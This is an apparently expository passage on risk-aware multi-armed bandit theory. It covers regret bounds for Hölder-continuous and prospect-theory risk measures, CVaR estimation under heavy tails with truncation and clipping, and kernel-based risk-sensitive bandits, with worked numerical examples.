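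Chang compares the sub-Gaussian version of $\rho$-NPTS with SRTS on such a problem, with two normal arms that have means 1.5 and 1 and variance 1. Because the variances are equal, both ratios rank the arms in the same order. $\rho$-NPTS approaches the asymptotic lower bound on this problem without using the fact that the rewards are normal.

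## Heavy tails, non-Lipschitz measures and structured arms

The standard regret theorem assumes that the risk measure is Lipschitz, that losses are sub-Gaussian, and that pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others. Its proof first uses optimism to limit pulls of a bad arm $i$ to rounds where $\Delta_i\le2w_i$, where $w_i$ is the arm's margin. It then derives the pull count from this inequality, and finally sums the failure probabilities. Dropping an assumption usually affects only one of these three steps.

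### Hölder continuity

A risk measure is Hölder continuous of order $a$, with $0<a\le1$, if

$$|\rho(F)-\rho(G)|\le H\,d(F,G)^a$$

for some constant $H$ and every pair of distributions in the class. Order 1 is the Lipschitz case. At order 1/2 with $H=1$, distributions only 0.0001 apart can have risks that differ by 0.01.

The distortion measure with $w(p)=\sqrt p$, which is coherent but not Lipschitz, has order 1/2 on bounded losses. Since $(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2\le|\sqrt p-\sqrt q|\,(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)=|p-q|$, losses in $[0,M]$ satisfy

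$$|\rho(F)-\rho(G)|\le\int_0^M\sqrt{|F(x)-G(x)|}\,dx\le M\,\|F-G\|_\infty^{1/2}.$$

The bound on losses matters here. If $\mathbb P(X>z)=1/z^2$ for $z\ge1$, the mean loss is 2, but the square-root distortion gives infinite risk.

Gopalan, Prashanth and colleagues (2016), in *Weighted bandits*, work out what this does to a confidence-bound policy. Their policy, W-UCB, is a lower-confidence-bound rule for costs despite its name. For a weight function $w$ of order $a$ with constant $H$, its margin after $m$ pulls is

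$$HM\Big(\frac{3\ln t}{2m}\Big)^{a/2},$$

which is $HM$ times the DKW radius raised to the power $a$. At $a=1/2$ the margin shrinks like $m^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many pulls instead of four. The condition $\Delta_i\le2w_i$ now gives

$$m\le\frac32\Big(\frac{2HM}{\Delta_i}\Big)^{2/a}\ln n .$$

With $H=M=1$ and $a=1/2$, this is $24\ln n/\Delta_i^4$ pulls and a regret of $24\ln n/\Delta_i^3$. The optimism step and the failure sum survive unchanged, because the DKW inequality still controls the empirical distribution. For general $a$, the regret theorem is

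$$R_n\le\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{3(2HM)^{2/a}\ln n}{2\,\Delta_i^{2/a-1}}+MK\Big(1+\frac{2\pi^2}{3}\Big).$$

| Order $a$ | Pulls of a bad arm | Regret from that arm | Gap-free regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Delta^{-2}\ln n$ | $\Delta^{-1}\ln n$ | $n^{0.5}$ |
| 0.69 | $\Delta^{-2.9}\ln n$ | $\Delta^{-1.9}\ln n$ | $n^{0.66}$ |
| 0.5 | $\Delta^{-4}\ln n$ | $\Delta^{-3}\ln n$ | $n^{0.75}$ |

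For a gap of 0.1 at order 1/2, the bound on wrong pulls is $240{,}000\ln n$, which exceeds the horizon $n$ until $n$ reaches about 3.6 million.

### Prospect theory

The order 0.69 in the table belongs to Tversky and Kahneman's weight function for losses. Cumulative prospect theory applies such weights to losses and gains separately. If gains are negative losses, the risk of an arm is

$$\rho(X)=\int_0^\infty w\big(\mathbb P(X>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^\infty w\big(\mathbb P(-X>z)\big)\,dz .$$

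The full theory also applies utility functions to gains and losses and allows $w$ to differ between the two. Gopalan and colleagues extend W-UCB to this version.

The motivating example is a choice between losing \$1 million with probability one in a million and losing \$1,000 with probability one in a thousand. Both arms lose \$1 on average, but most people prefer the second. Tversky and Kahneman's function also assigns the second a lower risk, about \$8 compared with \$72 for the first. The intended application is a navigation app that learns which route a commuter prefers. A small chance of an hours-long jam may matter more to the commuter than a slightly longer typical delay. A policy that learns average delays can therefore settle on the wrong route, and its regret then grows linearly with the horizon.

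Prashanth and Bhat state a regret of order $\ln n/\Delta$ for prospect-theory measures on bounded losses, the same as for Lipschitz measures. This rate cannot hold for every weight function. Their confidence margin shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln t/m}$. For a weight function of Hölder order 1/2, their concentration bound on the failure probability is then about $e^{-c(\ln t)^2/m}$, which is useless once $m$ exceeds $(\ln t)^2$. The last step of the proof, which sums these failure probabilities, therefore fails. Tan and colleagues quote the correct rate.

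### When the slower rate is necessary

Gopalan and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $n$, there are a weight function of order $a$ and a set of arms on which regret is at least of order $(HM)^{2/a}\ln n/\Delta^{2/a-1}$. No policy can therefore improve on W-UCB's rate over the whole class. But the bound guarantees only that one such weight function exists, so regret may be lower for other functions of order $a$.

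The number of pulls needed depends on where $w$ is steep. For example, the function $w$ that equals $\tfrac12+\sqrt{(p-\tfrac12)/2}$ above one half and $\tfrac12-\sqrt{(\tfrac12-p)/2}$ below it has order 1/2 and is steepest at $p=\tfrac12$. Under this $w$, arms that lose 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.52 have risks of 0.5 and 0.6. Telling them apart takes about $1{,}250\ln n$ pulls, and a risk gap of $\Delta$ generally takes about $\ln n/(8\Delta^4)$.

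The function $\sqrt p$ is steep only near zero, where each observed loss is very informative. Loss probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04 give risks of 0.1 and 0.2, the same gap as before, but the policy can rule out the smaller probability for the worse arm after about $39\ln n$ pulls. This holds generally. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is at least $(\sqrt{\mathbb P(X>z)}-\sqrt{\mathbb P(Y>z)})^2$ at every threshold $z$. Integrating the square roots over $[0,1]$ gives

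$$|\rho(F)-\rho(G)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(F,G)} .$$

The divergence $D_i$, which sets the minimum exploration for any policy, is therefore at least $\Delta_i^2$, so the lower bound on pulls is at most $\ln n/\Delta_i^2$. The Thompson-sampling policy $\rho$-NPTS, which needs only continuity, reaches that lower bound asymptotically for bounded losses with bounded densities.

A confidence-bound policy can achieve the ordinary rate too. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved inequalities for relative errors in empirical probabilities, which bound the error in $\sqrt{\mathbb P(X>z)}$ at all thresholds simultaneously by a multiple of $\sqrt{\ln t/m}$. Using this multiple as the confidence margin gives a bound of about $80\ln n/\Delta^2$ pulls. For arm A (a loss of 1 with probability 0.1) against a guaranteed loss of 0.2, that is about $5{,}900\ln n$ pulls, compared with about $131{,}500\ln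 n$ for the W-UCB bound and a minimum of about $30\ln n$ for any policy. Tversky and Kahneman's function also avoids the slow rate, because its slope is infinite only at probabilities 0 and 1 and its exponent exceeds 1/2.

### Why heavy tails break the empirical estimate

Insurance claims and financial losses often have tails too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. CVaR is still Lipschitz under the Wasserstein distance for any loss with a finite mean, but the empirical distribution no longer converges reliably enough for the rest of the argument to hold.

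A single loss of size $z$ among $m$ observations can raise the estimated CVaR by about $z/(\tau m)$. Suppose $\mathbb P(X>z)=z^{-3}$ for $z\ge1$, so the variance is 0.75. In 10,000 draws, the chance that any loss exceeds 6,000 is about five in 100 million, and one such loss raises the average by about 0.6. For normal losses with the same variance, the probability that the average is off by at least 0.5 in a given direction is below $e^{-1600}$.

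Prashanth and Bhat treat losses with finite moments of some order $\beta>2$. Their published bound on the Wasserstein error decays exponentially in the sample size for errors up to 1, and only polynomially for larger ones. The example contradicts the exponential part, because the chance that one enormous loss causes even a small error falls only polynomially. They consider the small-error bounds satisfactory and suggest truncation as a possible remedy for the large-error bounds, but the small-error bounds need it too.

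An enormous loss on the best arm can raise its index above the others', and the policy then stops pulling that arm until the slowly growing margin lowers the index again. On a bad arm, such a loss is harmless because it only makes the policy pull that arm less. For a plain empirical estimate to fail with probability at most $t^{-4}$, its margin must grow like a power of $t$. The resulting pull count grows like $n^{4/(\beta-1)}$, which is sublinear only if moments above the fifth are finite.

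### Truncation

Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, assume only that $\mathbb E|X|^r<u$ for some known $r$ between 1 and 2 and some known $u$. Below $r=2$ the variance may be infinite. Their estimator ignores losses that are implausibly large for their place in the sequence:

$$\frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^m X_i\,\mathbf 1\{\hat v\le X_i\le B_i\},\qquad B_i=\Big(\frac{u\,i}{\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)^{1/r},$$

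where $\hat v$ is the estimated value-at-risk and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. The limit rises with $i$, so a loss that the estimator ignores early on may count later.

The limit balances two errors. Ignoring losses above $B$ changes the mean by at most $u/B^{r-1}$, which falls as $B$ rises. Random error contributes a term of order $B\ln(1/\delta)/m$, which rises with $B$. They are equal at $B=(um/\ln(1/\delta))^{1/r}$, where each is $u^{1/r}(\ln(1/\delta)/m)^{(r-1)/r}$. Dividing by $\tau$ gives the error for CVaR. Accordingly, Prashanth and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

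$$8\exp\big(-c\,m\,(\tau\varepsilon)^{r/(r-1)}\big).$$

At $r=2$ the exponent is $c\,m\,\tau^2\varepsilon^2$, the same form as for sub-Gaussian losses.

Two features make this estimator awkward for a bandit. The constant $c$ depends on the density near the quantile, which the policy does not know, so $c$ cannot go into a margin. Prashanth and colleagues apply their bounds to successive rejects, which needs no margin. The estimator also counts an ignored loss as zero. Treatment B, which causes one day of illness in 95 per cent of patients and 30 days in the rest, has $\mathbb E[X^2]\approx46$. With $\delta=t^{-4}$ and $t=1{,}000$, the estimator would ignore every bad reaction among the first 540 patients. (The theorem requires continuous losses, but smoothing these slightly would change little.)

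Clipping avoids both problems for non-negative losses. The policy replaces each loss above $B$ by $B$ and takes the CVaR of the clipped sample. For a fixed threshold $\xi$ in the CVaR formula, Bernstein's inequality bounds the error in the average excess without using a density. Checking $m$ evenly spaced thresholds covers the others, at the cost of an extra $\ln m$ inside the margin. The optimism step and the failure sum then go through as before, and the pull count becomes a constant times

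$$\Big(\frac{u^{1/r}}{\tau\Delta_i}\Big)^{r/(r-1)}\ln n .$$

At $r=2$ this has the familiar $1/\Delta^2$. At $r=1.5$ it is $1/\Delta^3$, and regret grows like $\ln n/\Delta^2$.

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had found the same pattern for the mean in *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), using the truncated mean and two other robust estimators. They showed that a finite variance is enough for regret of the sub-Gaussian order. With fewer finite moments, worst-case regret grows like $n^{1/r}$, and they proved that no policy can do better.

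### What the policy has to know about the tail

Policies that target the mean need some restriction on the tails. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2021) notes that the lower bound on regret becomes infinite if arms can have any distribution. Bubeck and colleagues' policies need both $r$ and $u$ as inputs, and *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) shows that a policy without them must in general have higher regret. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) gives a policy that needs neither number and loses only a logarithmic factor, but it assumes symmetric distributions. Treatment B is far from symmetric, as are most arms with rare large losses.

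A policy for CVaR can work without a moment bound. The index from the DKW band discards the worst share $c$ of an arm's losses, so it stays below the true CVaR with high probability however heavy the tail is. The earlier bound of $4\ln(\sqrt2\,n)/d_i^2+3$ pulls also holds, where $d_i$ is the supremum distance from the arm's distribution to the nearest one that is as good as the best arm.

Suppose $\tau=0.2$ and there are two arms, one with $\mathbb P(X>z)=z^{-3}$, whose CVaR is about 2.57, and one that always loses 2. Then $d_i\approx0.043$, and the policy pulls the worse arm at most about 30,600 times in a million pulls, without needing $r$ or $u$. The guarantee is weaker when gaps are small. For non-negative losses with a finite second moment, $d_i$ can be as small as order $\Delta_i^2$, so the bound on wrong pulls can grow as $\Delta_i^{-4}$, compared with $\Delta_i^{-2}$ with clipping.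 Under the supremum distance, heavy tails make CVaR behave like a Hölder measure of order 1/2.

### The Waterloo policies

In the doctoral thesis *Multi-Armed Bandits with Risk-Aware Performance Measures* (University of Waterloo), Hu (2026) develops lower-confidence-bound policies for three kinds of tail measure. The first uses expected shortfall, also called CVaR. Hu proves new concentration bounds for the empirical value-at-risk and expected shortfall, and derives regret guarantees for light and heavy tails.

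The second policy uses range value-at-risk, which averages the quantiles between two levels:

$$\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_\alpha^\beta\mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du,\qquad \alpha<\beta<1 .$$

The index from the DKW band is a range value-at-risk of the observed losses, with $\beta=1-c$. It trims the largest losses to allow for estimation error, and it trims less as data accumulate. When range value-at-risk is the objective, the worst outcomes are ignored however much data there is. For example, between levels 0.90 and 0.95, treatment B has a range value-at-risk of one day, however long the bad reaction lasts. The measure is not coherent, because its weights drop to zero for the worst losses.

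Hu's analysis of this policy relies on a uniform concentration argument for sorted observations and extends to continuous distributions with non-decreasing hazard rates. The hazard rate is the density at $z$ divided by the probability of exceeding $z$. If it never decreases, the upper tail is no heavier than exponential. The extension covers exponential losses, which are not sub-Gaussian, but excludes power-law tails, whose hazard rate decreases. A third policy covers a broad class of spectral measures that includes those used by the other two policies. In Hu's experiments on synthetic and financial data, the policies consistently outperformed existing risk-aware methods.

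### Arms that resemble one another

If the arms are doses of a drug, there may be infinitely many, and a bound that sums regret over arms is useless. But similar doses should have similar effects, so each observation also gives information about nearby doses.

In *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, Devdan Dey, Sujoy Bhore and Avishek Ghosh study prospect-theory risk in this setting. In terms of losses, action $x$ gives $f(x)+\varepsilon_x$, where $f$ is an unknown function from a known class and $\varepsilon_x$ is mean-zero noise. The noise distribution may differ between actions, but the main results assume it is known, so learning the risks reduces to learning $f$.

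This works because of the stability under shifts mentioned earlier, which means that raising $f(x)$ by $h$ changes the risk by at most $2h$. The bound holds because the shift moves the lower limits of both integrals in the prospect-theory formula by $h$, and the integrands never exceed 1. Value-at-risk satisfies this condition even though its weight function is discontinuous.

The general policy, NPCB, fits $f$ by least squares and keeps every function in the class that is close enough to the fit on past actions. It then picks the action whose risk is best under the most favourable of these functions. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

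$$\sqrt{n\,\dim_E\,\ln N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. The Eluder dimension $\dim_E$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the earlier actions never determine the value of the next, because two functions can nearly agree on the earlier actions and still differ on the next. For linear functions of $d$ variables, regret is of order $d\sqrt n$, which Gopalan and colleagues had already obtained for routes through a road network.

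This proof still uses optimism, and the regret in each round is still at most a multiple of the uncertainty about the chosen action. Because the policy may never choose the same action twice, the proof bounds the total uncertainty over all rounds instead of counting pulls.

For smooth functions, a kernel specifies how strongly values at nearby actions are related. The general bound can be very loose in this setting. With one variable and a Matérn kernel of smoothness 2.5, a standard model of moderately smooth functions, it grows like $n^{1.3}$, which is faster than linear and so guarantees nothing. KCB, a policy designed for kernels, improves this to $n^{0.67}$. CPT-BPE, which works in phases and eliminates actions that are clearly too risky, reaches $n^{0.58}$, the same exponent as the corresponding bound for the mean. Over a continuum of actions, CPT-BPE also needs the risk to vary smoothly,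 so that a fine grid contains a nearly optimal action.

In a test with 49 related actions and up to 64,000 rounds, KCB had the lowest average regret throughout, despite the weaker exponent in its regret bound. CPT-BPE had lower regret than W-UCB only from 16,000 rounds onward, even though the kernel policies were given the noise distribution and W-UCB had to estimate each action's distribution separately.

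According to the paper, risk sensitivity does not worsen the growth rate of regret. This is less surprising when the noise distribution is known. For any coherent measure, translation equivariance gives $\rho(f(x)+\varepsilon_x)=f(x)+\rho(\varepsilon_x)$, and the second term is known before the first pull. The policy therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem about means, with a known constant added for each action, and never has to learn about rare losses.

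A further version, NPCB-Learned, also estimates the noise distribution. On four test problems with rare losses, its regret was 20 to 26 times that of a policy given the distribution, and on a fifth, with rare gains, it was nearly 2,000 times that of such a policy. Its regret bound contains the factor $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the noise density over its whole range. If 5 per cent of patients are ill for between two and 30 days, the density somewhere in that range is at most $0.05/28$ per day, so the factor is at least 560 days.
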